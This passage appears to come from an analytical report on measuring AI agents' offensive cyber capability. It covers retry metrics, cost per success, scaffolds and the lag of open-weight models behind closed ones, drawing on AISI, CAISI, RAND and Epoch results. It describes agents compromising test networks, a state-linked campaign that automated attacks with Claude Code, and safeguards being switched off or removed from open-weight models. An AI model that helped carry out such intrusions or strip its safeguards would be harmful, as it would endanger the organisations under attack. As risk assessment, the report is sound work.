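Developers of ordinary business agents worry instead about how often runs fail, since one failed run can leave a customer's records wrong. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which ran 507 business tasks 20 times each, reports pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed, alongside pass@k. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass^k is pᵏ. A model with a 90% success rate is then almost certain to succeed at least once in twenty attempts, but has only a 12% chance of succeeding every time. An attack whose steps can't be retried is limited in the same way.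 If it has ten steps, each with a 90% chance of success, it has a 35% chance of succeeding overall.

### The 2025 experiment by Wei and colleagues

Wei and colleagues tested how much a small amount of compute could improve an open-weight model on cyber tasks without help from an expert or a stronger model. They used a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder and 36 test tasks from InterCode CTF, a benchmark based on a competition for high-school students. Before any changes, the agent's average score for a single attempt was 0.58. The changes they tested included allowing more attempts, allowing longer runs, and having the model improve its own instructions, software or training.

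With 8 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which cost under $36, the best result was more than 40% above the baseline, up from 0.58 to at least 0.81. That budget covered all 36 tasks, or about a dollar per task.

Much of this gain may come from the retries. The baseline is a single-attempt score, while the best results in resettable environments come from tests that allowed many attempts. If every task had a 58% chance of success per attempt, two attempts would raise the score to 82%. A large gain over a single-attempt baseline is therefore weak evidence that the agent got better. Wei and colleagues found that one of their other changes beat plain repetition, but 36 tasks is a small sample, and their confidence intervals reflect variation between runs, not the choice of tasks.

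Longer attempts also meant fewer attempts under the fixed budget, which allowed up to 33 per task at the standard length but only 5 at two and a half times that length. In the single-attempt setting, longer runs stopped helping after about 2.5 GPU-hours, partly because the agent tended to repeat the same command. With further training, the model did better on single attempts at its development tasks but worse when allowed many attempts, because its attempts had become too similar.

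The benchmarks are now largely obsolete for measuring strong models. Before Wei and colleagues published, *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) had already reported a score of 95% on InterCode CTF using multiple attempts. Wei and colleagues also used Cybench, a harder set of 40 puzzles from professional competitions. In April 2026, Anthropic reported in its system card for Mythos Preview that the model had solved all 35 of the Cybench puzzles it tried in each of ten trials. Anthropic no longer considers Cybench informative enough about frontier models.

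Open-weight models score nearly as high as closed ones on Cybench. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) measured an average success rate of 86.4% for the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash and 94.1% for the closed GPT-5.5. Even a perfect score would be only 16% higher than DeepSeek's, so the 40% gain in the 2025 experiment can't be carried over to current models on these tests. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) describes newer benchmarks from Irregular and others that are meant to resemble real operations more closely.

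Retries still matter on harder tests. AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed "Cooling Tower", a cyber range no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts (quoted in Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). At that rate, five attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success.

Small samples make such projections very uncertain. Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts at "The Last Ones". If its true success rate were 10%, it would have a 65% chance of at least one success in another ten attempts. But the true rate is so uncertain that this chance could be anywhere from under 3% to over 99%.

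### Cost per success

A success rate of 1% sounds low, but it may not be much of a barrier if attempts are cheap. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes reporting the cost per success as well:

- Cost per success = total cost of all attempts / number of successful attempts

If each attempt costs $1 and one in a hundred succeeds, the average cost per success is $100, but actual spending would vary widely. There would be a 37% chance of no success after 100 attempts, and someone who wanted a 95% chance of succeeding would have to budget about $300.

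The cost of a successful run understates the cost of achieving a success, because it leaves out the failed runs. On one of Irregular's own challenges, a closed frontier model succeeded in 4.16% of runs. A successful run cost $7.15 on average, but the cost per success, including failed runs, was $965. Failed runs cost more because they continue until they reach the limit, while successful runs stop when they reach the goal. On a second challenge, the success rate was 1.7%, a successful run cost $2.87 and the cost per success was $224.

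These estimates may be very imprecise. A 4.16% success rate could come from one success in 24 runs, or two in 48. If the count was that low, one more or one fewer success would greatly change the cost per success.

If no attempt succeeds, the cost per success is undefined. Irregular therefore asks testers to report how much they spent before giving up, because a task that remains unsolved after $10,000 is very different from one abandoned after $2. Even 100 failures without a success are compatible with a success rate of up to about 3%. At $1 per attempt, the true cost per success could be as low as $33.

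A very low success rate can also be an early sign that later models will succeed more reliably. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, succeeded far more reliably in a formal version of the test. Both models are closed, and the test left out some of the browser's defences.

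Cost per success also depends on how long each attempt may run. AISI and Irregular found that this cost falls and then rises as the limit increases. When the limit is too low, almost every attempt ends before the model can finish, so the tester pays for many failures and few successes. Raising it too far makes the tester pay for longer runs of attempts that will fail anyway.

The table illustrates this with a hypothetical model that makes 100 attempts at one task, at $1 per million tokens. Each attempt stops when it succeeds or reaches the limit.

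| Token limit per attempt (invented) | Successes in 100 attempts | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | $100 | $100 |
| 2 million | 4 | $199 | $50 |
| 5 million | 20 | $487 | $24 |
| 10 million | 32 | $887 | $28 |
| 20 million | 38 | $1,567 | $41 |
| 50 million | 40 | $3,427 | $86 |

The cost per success is lowest at 5 million tokens, but the success rate keeps rising up to 50 million. Going from 20 million to 50 million tokens adds two successes for another $1,860, or $930 per additional success.

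The better token limit depends on whether the target can be reset. One attempt at the 50-million-token limit costs about $34 on average and has a 40% chance of success. The same money would buy seven attempts at the 5-million-token limit, with a combined 79% chance of at least one success. If the target allows only one attempt, the 50-million-token limit is better, with a 40% chance of success compared with 20% at the 5-million-token limit.

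Short attempts can't always replace long ones, though. No model finished "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million tokens, so 10-million-token attempts would all have failed on that range, no matter how many were run.

AISI and Irregular drew their curves from subsets of difficult challenges, and the lowest point will vary with the model and task. Results from Kassianik and colleagues show the rising side of the curve for an open-weight model. With a limit of $0.80 per attempt, DeepSeek V4 Flash had a success rate of 76.1% on Cybench, at $1.03 per solved task. Raising the limit to $2.10 increased the success rate to 86.4% and the average cost to $1.45 per solved task, so each additional solved task cost about $4.60.

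### When failures have consequences

Pass@k and cost per success both leave out any consequence of a failed attempt other than the money lost. The main objection to using them for risk assessment is that failure often has other consequences for attackers. It may alert the defenders, lead them to fix the weakness, or lock the attacker out, and in that case a high pass@k would overstate the danger.

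Repeated attempts help much less if there is even a moderate chance of being shut out after a failure. In the earlier example, where each attempt has a 5% chance of success, twenty attempts give a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. If each failure also had a one-in-ten chance of ending the attacker's access for good, that would fall to 33%, and with a one-in-five chance it would fall to 21%. If the first failure always ended access, the chance would be 5%, the same as for a single attempt.

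Wei and colleagues accept this point and conclude that the two kinds of environment need separate risk assessments. They used pass@k for resettable environments and only the single-attempt score for stateful ones. They found that, with a small compute budget, the main risk comes from methods that are usually feasible only when the attacker can start again. Irregular similarly considers cost per success an unsuitable measure for a skilled attacker targeting one sensitive system, where a single failure can close off that route of attack. The relevant measure is then whether the attacker can succeed within very few attempts.

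The single-attempt score can also understate the risk, because some attackers don't care which system they break into. Irregular applies its metric mainly to such attackers, who go after many systems and accept that most attempts will fail. Suppose an attack always works on one system in twenty and never on the others. Twenty attempts at one randomly chosen system still have a 5% chance of success, but one attempt at each of twenty randomly chosen systems has a 64% chance. Lockouts on individual systems would not prevent this, because the attacker fails at most once on each.

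Current tests do not establish how often real defenders would stop such attempts. In the RAND report *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues conclude that useful assessments probably now need active defenders, which would make them much more complex and expensive to build.

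## What agent software adds

An agent scaffold runs the tools a model calls, returns the results, keeps a record of earlier steps and stops the run when the model finishes or the budget runs out. Some scaffolds do little more than this. In a common design called ReAct, the model takes an action, reads the result and repeats. More elaborate scaffolds give several copies of the model separate jobs, such as planning the work or checking it.

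### Compaction

A scaffold also has to work within the model's context window, which is the maximum number of tokens the model can handle at once. Suppose that the window holds 200,000 tokens, and that each step adds 2,000 tokens to a history that the scaffold re-sends in full every time. The window is full at step 100, after the model has processed about 10 million tokens. If the run had to end there, a budget of 50 million tokens would be no more useful than a budget of 10 million.

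Compaction, which AISI and Irregular used for their long runs, gets around this by replacing older material with a summary. At AISI's usual limit of 2.5 million tokens, the agent in this example would stop at about step 50, with the window only half full, so compaction would make no difference. It matters for long runs, but a summary can leave out a detail that the agent needs later.

### Same model, different scaffold

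For UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, staff spent two weeks improving the scaffold around one leading model, which raised its success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The best scaffold reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that a non-optimised one used, a saving equivalent to almost three doublings of the token budget.

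The inference compute a task requires depends on the software around the model as well as the model itself. People can keep improving that software after an open-weight model is released, so the same weights may later need fewer tokens for the same task, with no further training.

Differences between scaffolds can be larger on a real network. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) compared AI agents with ten professionals on a university network of about 8,000 machines, under the university's rules. They ran GPT-5 in three scaffolds and scored each by the difficulty and severity of the weaknesses it found. Their own scaffold, built for long tasks, scored 53.2, compared with 38.6 for Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, and 19.4 for an older research agent.

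On the Cybench puzzles, by contrast, GPT-5 solved 48.6% with the new scaffold and 45.9% with the older agent, a difference of about one puzzle. Lin and colleagues say their scaffold improves planning and execution but doesn't add security knowledge, so they did not expect it to help much on short puzzles.

Part of the gap on the network comes from running time. Codex stopped in under 20 minutes and the older agent in just under two hours, while the new scaffold ran for all ten hours that counted towards the score. The comparison therefore reflects both how well each scaffold directed the model and how much inference compute it got the model to use. The choice of model mattered at least as much, as the new scaffold scored 95.2 with a mixture of other closed models.

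Commercial agents don't always beat simple ones. METR (2026) compared Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code with its own general-purpose scaffolds on software tasks, using the same model in each pair. Neither product gave a significantly longer time horizon. When METR resampled the results for Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat a plain ReAct loop in 50.7% of the samples.

### Specialised scaffolds and newer models

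Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026), in *Baselines Before Architecture*, examined how much specialised security software adds to a general coding agent. They ran Codex twice on 104 web security puzzles with each of three OpenAI models, then compared its scores with published results for specialised systems that used the same or a closely matched model.

| Model | Codex, average of single attempts | Codex, solved in at least one of two attempts | Specialised system, published score |
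|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.3% | 77.9% | 76.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 79.8% | 88.5% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 95.2% | no matched result |

The specialised systems beat a single Codex attempt by 9.6 and 5.2 points. Replacing GPT-5 with GPT-5.5, without changing the software, added 25 points. With a second attempt, Codex also passed the specialised systems' published scores, although that comparison gives Codex an extra try and only applies to targets that reset.

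The choice of general agent made a bigger difference than specialised software did. With GPT-5 and the same spending cap, Codex averaged 67%, while two other coding agents averaged 53% and 50%. The other two also used far fewer tokens, because they gave up earlier on many of the puzzles. Codex scored lower with both versions of security-specific instructions that Dhakal and colleagues tried.

These gaps are approximate because Dhakal and colleagues did not rerun the specialised systems and had to repair about 40 of the puzzles. They also raised the spending cap for each newer model, from $0.75 per puzzle to $5. The higher cap doesn't explain the whole improvement, since GPT-5.5 solved 89 of the 104 puzzles for no more than $0.75 each.

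Results on 30 puzzles from the same collection were similar. Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, found that a simple agent solved 9 with GPT-4.1 and 19 with GPT-5, counting a puzzle as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. Adding planning and review stages left the total at 19 but made the agent more consistent, raising successful runs from 45 to 53 out of 90. The average cost per puzzle fell from $0.90 to $0.59.

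The extra structure therefore made the model more likely to solve a puzzle on a single attempt, without changing which puzzles it could solve in three. That would matter most to an attacker who can't retry. Claude Code, running Opus 4.5, also solved 19 puzzles, with one attempt at each. Its 63% success rate was slightly above the most structured agent's 59% per run, but the two used different models.

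### Why the scaffold has no fixed share

The simplest way to divide the credit is to assume that models and scaffolds contribute separately:

- Score ≈ overall average + model effect + scaffold effect

*Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) fits this formula to public results on software problems. The scaffold effects span 37.6 percentage points and the model effects span 47.9. The formula accounts for 98.9% of the variation in scores, but a close fit was almost guaranteed because the formula has 16 adjustable numbers and the analysis uses only 20 scores, from 10 scaffolds and 7 models.

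The formula also assumes that a scaffold helps every model equally, which other tests contradict. Preliminary results from METR suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct than in a more elaborate scaffold, while GPT-5 does better in the elaborate one. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) concludes that the effects of scaffold and model "are not cleanly separable", because the scaffold limits the available approaches and the model determines how well they are used.

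Changing the scaffold can also change how models rank against each other. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how consistent model rankings are across scaffolds, with higher scores for more consistent rankings. The score was 0.85 on one benchmark and only 0.15 on another, though the low estimate is very uncertain. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) describes an earlier study of 33 scaffolds in which absolute scores shifted but the ranking of models stayed stable. A stable ranking is of limited help in assessing misuse, because the concern is whether a model can complete a task at all.

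AISI and Irregular could not precisely separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's either, though their long runs suggested that the model contributed more. Scaffolds may also matter less than they did. On a set of software problems, UK AISI found that the advantage of the best outside scaffolds over a basic one peaked at almost 40% in late 2024 and has since shown signs of shrinking. UK AISI cautions that this may be because the benchmark has become too easy or because scaffold developers have not caught up with the newest models.

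### Open-weight models in general-purpose scaffolds

Most of these comparisons use closed models. Testers of open-weight models needed little custom software. CAISI, which rated GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities as similar to those of Opus 4.6, used the ReAct agent built into Inspect, a publicly available testing package. It tuned the agent for only one benchmark, on exploit development, to match that benchmark's public version. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) describes running GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on security puzzles with the agent software in its default configuration.

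Results from a basic scaffold may understate what a model can do. CAISI notes that its scores on one software benchmark tend to be lower than other testers', probably because its instructions, scaffolding and token budgets differ from theirs.

Scaffolds designed for closed models can also help open-weight ones. *AgencyBench* (2026), a benchmark of long general tasks, includes a test on ten scenarios in which researchers replaced its own scaffold with Anthropic's agent kit. The open-weight models GLM-4.6 and MiniMax-M2 improved by 10.6% and 8.6%, while Claude Opus 4.5 improved by 20.5%. Open-weight models may therefore benefit less from such software than the models it was designed for, but ten scenarios outside cybersecurity are weak evidence.

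### RAND's tests with novices and with an agent

RAND, a US research organisation, first studied what people with limited skills could do with ordinary chatbots. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial, run from September 2025 to January 2026, in which half of the 157 participants had access to AI.

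For complete attacks, the differences between the groups were generally not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder challenges. The clearest sign of a benefit was on the easiest challenge, where the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher for novices with AI than for novices without it. The difference was 5 points for participants with technical backgrounds.

RAND then gave the same challenges to an agent, Claude Code, using two closed-weight models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 (Sperisen et al., June 2026). The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, compared with the eight hours allowed for human participants, at a total cost of under $20. The prompts contained no meaningful cyber knowledge, and people intervened only to work around hung processes.

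Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone able to install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. They infer this from how little help the agent needed, as no novices took part in the second test. The test also does not isolate the effect of the agent software, because the models were newer than those in the trial too. In one case, a model saved time and money by using progress a different model had already made on the same target, so some of the reported times and costs may be too low for a fresh start. The challenges also had no active defenders.

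RAND did not test an open-weight model, but one could plausibly solve many of the same challenges, since CAISI rates GLM-5.2 close to Opus 4.6 and these runs were short. RAND's cost figure would not apply, because it depends on Anthropic's prices and on how many tokens Anthropic's models use. Installation would also be different. Claude Code normally connects to a model hosted by someone else, while a person using GLM-5.2 needs either a very large amount of memory or a company to host the model.

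In the trial by Aguirre and colleagues, half the participants with AI access had a model refuse a request, which made them less efficient. Refusals would be less of an obstacle with an open-weight model, since users can remove its safeguards.

### Custom engineering as a barrier

Anthropic reported that in mid-2025, models using a purpose-built toolkit fully compromised 5 of 10 test networks and partly compromised 4 more, but failed almost completely without it. The toolkit's developers had built some of it for those particular scenarios, so it would have needed new parts to threaten real networks.

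The barrier was lower by January 2026. Anthropic's tests, quoted in Schneier on Security's *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities* (2026), found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could succeed on a minority of the networks with only standard, publicly available software. Anthropic reported that the model still succeeded in only two of five trials on one network, and made no meaningful progress on five of the nine networks without the toolkit. None of the networks had active defences.

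Well-resourced attackers may still build their own software. Just Security describes a campaign, disclosed in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group combined Claude Code with custom scaffolding and automated 80–90% of the operation. The case doesn't show how much the group could have done without the custom scaffolding.

Software that coordinates many agents may also greatly improve the results of large searches. CyberScoop reports an Anthropic test on 15 open-source projects in which agents that shared information found 266 vulnerabilities, while agents working separately found 21. Both models in the test were closed, and the counts don't measure how serious the vulnerabilities were.

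Writing software is no longer the main obstacle for less skilled attackers. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a person or small group with low-to-medium technical ability who used commercial AI services to compromise over 600 devices in more than 55 countries. The amount of custom software that AI wrote for them would normally suggest a well-resourced development team.

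Yet the attackers largely failed at anything beyond the simplest attack routes. AWS found that they could not work out why an attempt had failed or adapt when conditions differed from the AI's plan, and that they moved on when they met stronger defences. They still caused widespread harm. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), an analysis of real misuse cases at Anthropic, similarly questions whether an attacker's technical sophistication is a good guide to the risk they pose.

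Skill can also reduce the inference compute an attack needs. In Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, three closed models from 2025 generally did well on ten lab challenges when testers gave them a specific target. With a broader and more realistic assignment, they were less effective and cost more to run. Someone who knows where to look can therefore use fewer tokens than a novice, whose search may still fail.

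## What cyber tests cost with open-weight models

In its July 2026 comparison of open and closed models, AISI recorded each test's cost and each model's score. Some open-weight runs cost as little as about a dollar for 100 million tokens. These prices mean little without the results, because the cheapest long runs fell well short of finishing.

### AISI's July 2026 comparison

AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which it chose as candidates for the most cyber-capable open-weight model at the time of their release. Each model made five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Of the tasks, 18 suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit people with roughly one to three years in the field, 19 need three to ten years, and 8 need more than ten. Each model also made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens on "The Last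 Ones", the 32-step simulated corporate network.

AISI then found the closed model that each open-weight model matched in performance and counted the months between their releases, which it calls the capability lag. AISI treats this lag as time for defenders to strengthen their systems using the strongest closed models, before similar capabilities become available without the same safeguards.

On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 (June 2026) did about as well at all four difficulty levels as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On the range, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. AISI summarises these results as a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

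DeepSeek V4-Pro's result on the range doesn't fit that summary. It did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was seven months older and already behind the cyber frontier, so V4-Pro must lag the frontier by more than seven months on long attacks.

AISI says its set-up probably underestimates the open-weight models slightly, because AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from them. It also warned in July that the narrower gap did not predict whether open-weight models would reproduce the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

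### What the runs cost

| What AISI priced | Closed model | Open-weight model | Closed cost divided by open cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One range run of 100 million tokens | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: about $46 | 1.8 |
| One range run of 100 million tokens | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 | 71 |
| Average task that both models always solved | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 | 2.5 |
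| Average task that both models always solved | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 | 45 |

All these figures use the prices the models' developers advertised at the time. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so for those models the table shows what the developers would have charged, not what AISI paid.

The range figures are the price of a fixed number of tokens, regardless of what the model achieves with them. Someone could buy 71 DeepSeek V4-Pro runs for the price of one Opus run, but whether that would help depends on each run's chance of finishing the range. If that chance were 1%, 71 runs would have a 51% chance of at least one success. Ten runs are too few to distinguish a 1% chance from zero.

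In CyberScoop's *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, Albert Ziegler of XBOW, which sells automated security testing, says that users can afford to give cheaper models more time, and that these models then sometimes overtake stronger ones. He says this didn't work six months earlier because an open model would get lost on a long task. AISI's results suggest that some open models still get lost on long tasks.

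The task figures are a fairer comparison because both models got the same result. But they cover only tasks that both models solved on every attempt, so they leave out the cost of harder ones. The set of tasks also differs for each pair of models, so the $6.12 for GLM-5.2 and the $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro are not directly comparable.

The range and narrow-task figures also differ in price per token. An Opus range run cost about 85 cents per million tokens. At that rate, five full attempts at a narrow task would cost less than $11, but AISI gives $15.17 for Opus 4.6. Either the narrow tasks involve more new text and output, which cost more than re-read text, or the figure comes from runs with a higher token limit.

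Prices for re-read text may also explain why GLM-5.2's cost advantage was smaller on the range. GLM's price for re-read text is about 6% of its output price, compared with 2% for Opus 4.6. A 100-million-token run with the same mix of tokens as the engineer's coding sessions would cost as much as 7.5 million output tokens with GLM and 3.2 million with Opus. A model with low list prices can therefore lose part of its cost advantage on long runs.

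### Exploit development and combined scores

CAISI reached a similar estimate for GLM-5.2 by a different method. Its assessment, also from July 2026, puts the model's cyber capabilities level with those of Opus 4.6, a lag of four months. CAISI combined several benchmarks using item response theory, which estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every task from all the results together. On CAISI's scale, an extra 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. In the simplest form of the method:

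- Odds of solving a task = 10^((ability − difficulty) / 400)

A model whose ability score equals a task's difficulty score has a 50% chance of solving the task. A model 400 points stronger has a 91% chance (odds of 10 to 1). Researchers can use these scores to compare models that did not all take the same tests, but a single ability score can hide large differences in how well a model does on different kinds of task.

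ExploitBench, one of CAISI's benchmarks, contains 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. For each flaw, a model earns credit for up to 16 milestones on the way to a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. GLM-5.2 reached 21.4% of the milestones, while the closed models Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 reached about 40%.

Kimi K3, released in July, scored 32% in the joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI, while the leading US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Kimi K3's score came entirely from partial progress. It did not reach the most serious milestone, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of the 41 flaws, while the leading models did so on an average of 20.

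The joint assessment scores GLM-5.2 at 24% on ExploitBench, not 21.4%. The difference is nearly three times CAISI's reported standard error, so a gap of two or three points between separate reports is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

Kimi K3 looks much closer to the frontier on Cybench, an older set of puzzles, than on ExploitBench. Kassianik and colleagues found that it solved 86.3% of Cybench, compared with 94.1% for GPT-5.5. UK AISI and CAISI estimated Kimi K3's overall cyber capability from ExploitBench alone, so they gave the estimate a wider margin of error.

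Exploit development can also cost far more than solving a puzzle. Lee (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3, a newer open-weight model, built working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser at roughly $1,000 each in a controlled test by the research group Epoch AI. The flaws already had published fixes, so the model did not have to find them. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the model's work as autonomous.

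### Why estimates of the lag differ

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are 6 to 7 months behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks. Barry measures this lag in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* using a cybersecurity version of Epoch's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report the October scores in *The Epoch Brief*. GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). The leading closed models scored 171.

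| Estimate | Open-weight model | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Narrow tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Narrow tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Range | Just under 7 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Range | More than 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Combined cyber benchmarks | 4 months |
| Mantell and Stewart | GLM-5.3 | Combined cyber benchmarks | 6–7 months |

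Part of the difference comes from how each group measures the lag. AISI measures from one release date to another, so its figure for a given pair of models never changes. Mantell and Stewart count back from the day they wrote. A lag measured this way grows by a month every month until a better open-weight model appears, then drops suddenly. Epoch's longer estimate is therefore compatible with AISI's and doesn't show that open-weight models fell further behind between July and October.

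Mantell and Stewart warn that some models' scores come from only a few tests. GLM-5.3's score differs by three points from that of a model released in March and by two points from that of one released in April, so a small error in its score could move the estimate by a month or more.

Open-weight models might be further behind in cybersecurity than in other areas, but the evidence is mixed. On its general index, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026, shorter than the lag it found in cybersecurity. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the newest open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind on general capability in December. However, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was less far behind on cyber tasks than overall. Its closest match overall was GPT-5.2, from December 2025, but on cyber tasks it matched a closed model released two months later.

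### Success at a fixed price

Comparing models at equal spending avoids having to decide which closed model counts as a match. Kassianik and colleagues gave each model three attempts at each of 39 Cybench puzzles, mostly with a cap of $2.10 per attempt. They stopped any attempt that went over the cap and counted it as a failure.

DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheaper relative of V4-Pro, made about 145 tool calls per attempt, compared with 21 for GPT-5.5. The 117 attempts with DeepSeek V4 Flash cost $48.88 in total, while GPT-5.5's cost $42.47. The open-weight model's tokens were cheap, but it needed so many more steps that it had no cost advantage here.

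Kassianik and colleagues published costs per solved puzzle of $1.45 for DeepSeek V4 Flash and $1.16 for GPT-5.5. They divided the cost of all three rounds by the average number of puzzles solved in one round. Cost per success usually means the total cost divided by the number of successful attempts, which gives about 48 cents for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 39 cents for GPT-5.5.

Refusals distort some of the closed models' results. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts, so its score of zero doesn't measure its ability. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 9.4% at first and 87.2% after OpenAI verified the testers' account, although other conditions may have changed between the two runs. DeepSeek V4 Flash did not refuse any attempts.

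Kassianik and colleagues also tested the models on defence, using 31 questions about recorded intrusions. The agent had to search security logs for the answers and could pay for some outside information. The researchers worked out how each model would have scored if every attempt had stopped at $0.80.

| Model | Attack puzzles solved, $0.80 cap | Attack puzzles solved, full budget | Defence points, $0.80 cap | Defence points, full budget |
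|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 74.1% | 81.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 91.3% | 93.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 73.0% | 73.0% |

They conclude that extra spending helps with attack puzzles but helps much less with defence, where success depends more on choosing the right searches. The results for Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4 Flash fit this, though Opus 4.8 had little room to improve on defence because it already had over 91% of the points at the lower cap. GPT-5.5, however, gained more on defence than on attack.

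A further test shows little about what more spending would do, so it adds little support for their conclusion. Doubling DeepSeek V4 Flash's cap on the defence questions, from $2.10 to $4.20, raised its score by only 0.9 points, but the model did not use the extra money. The run with the higher cap cost $39 in total, compared with $44 for the run with the lower cap.

The defence questions are also old and public. Without tools or logs, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 earned half the points or slightly more, probably because their training data included some of the answers. The study is therefore better evidence about the price of solving puzzles than about whether cheap inference favours attackers over defenders.

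### Kimi K3.1 Pro on better-defended ranges

By December, an open-weight model had reached the level that AISI saw models jump to in April. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, covers three new ranges with stronger security than "The Last Ones". Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. AISI uses Mythos 5, a closed model from June 2026, to represent the closed frontier at that time, though Anthropic had a more capable model by December.

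*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) gives the detailed results. Each attempt had a budget of 200 million tokens, twice the limit on "The Last Ones". Mythos 5 ran with its safeguards switched off, and Kimi K3.1 Pro ran as its developer offers it.

| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| "Doing Life": a small corporate network with baseline security, 23 steps | Finished 3 of 10 attempts, reached step 20 on average | Finished 2 of 10 attempts, reached step 19 on average |
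| "Doing Life Advanced": starts outside the network, with tighter security | Finished 1 of 10 attempts | Reached step 21 of 23 at best |
| "Zero Energy": no planted or known route in | Finished none of 12 attempts | Finished none of 12 attempts |

The samples are too small to show that the two models are equally capable. Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and two in ten with about 3% to 56%. The models' results matched on "Zero Energy" only because both failed. Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models solved that range in every completed run, so closed frontier models were still well ahead.

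Each successful Kimi K3.1 Pro run cost about $42 in API charges, according to Faisal. The figure is plausible. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* lists prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, with a 90% discount on cached input. At those prices, and with the token mix of the engineer's coding sessions, $42 would buy about 130 million tokens, which is below the 200 million limit.

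The $42 figure excludes failed attempts. If failures cost the same as successes, the cost per success would be about $140 on "Doing Life" and $420 on "Doing Life Advanced". The actual figures could be higher, since failed runs usually cost more than successful ones. The second estimate is hardly more than a guess, because there was only one success on the harder range.

AISI concludes that the lag between closed and open models has stayed about the same. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, within the 4 to 7 months that AISI measured in July, and its weights followed a few weeks later. Open models are now more capable than earlier ones were after a similar lag.

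### API prices and self-hosting

Most of these costs are API prices, the per-token rates a company charges to run a model on its own machines. Many companies can host the same open-weight model, each at its own prices. Kassianik and colleagues averaged three hosts' prices for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and an attempt at a Cybench puzzle cost about 57 cents and used 21 tool calls. At the rate in AISI's range figure, 57 cents would buy nearly 48 million tokens, or more than 2 million per tool call. A puzzle is unlikely to need that many tokens, so the two teams must have assumed very different prices for the same model, different discounts for cached text, or both.

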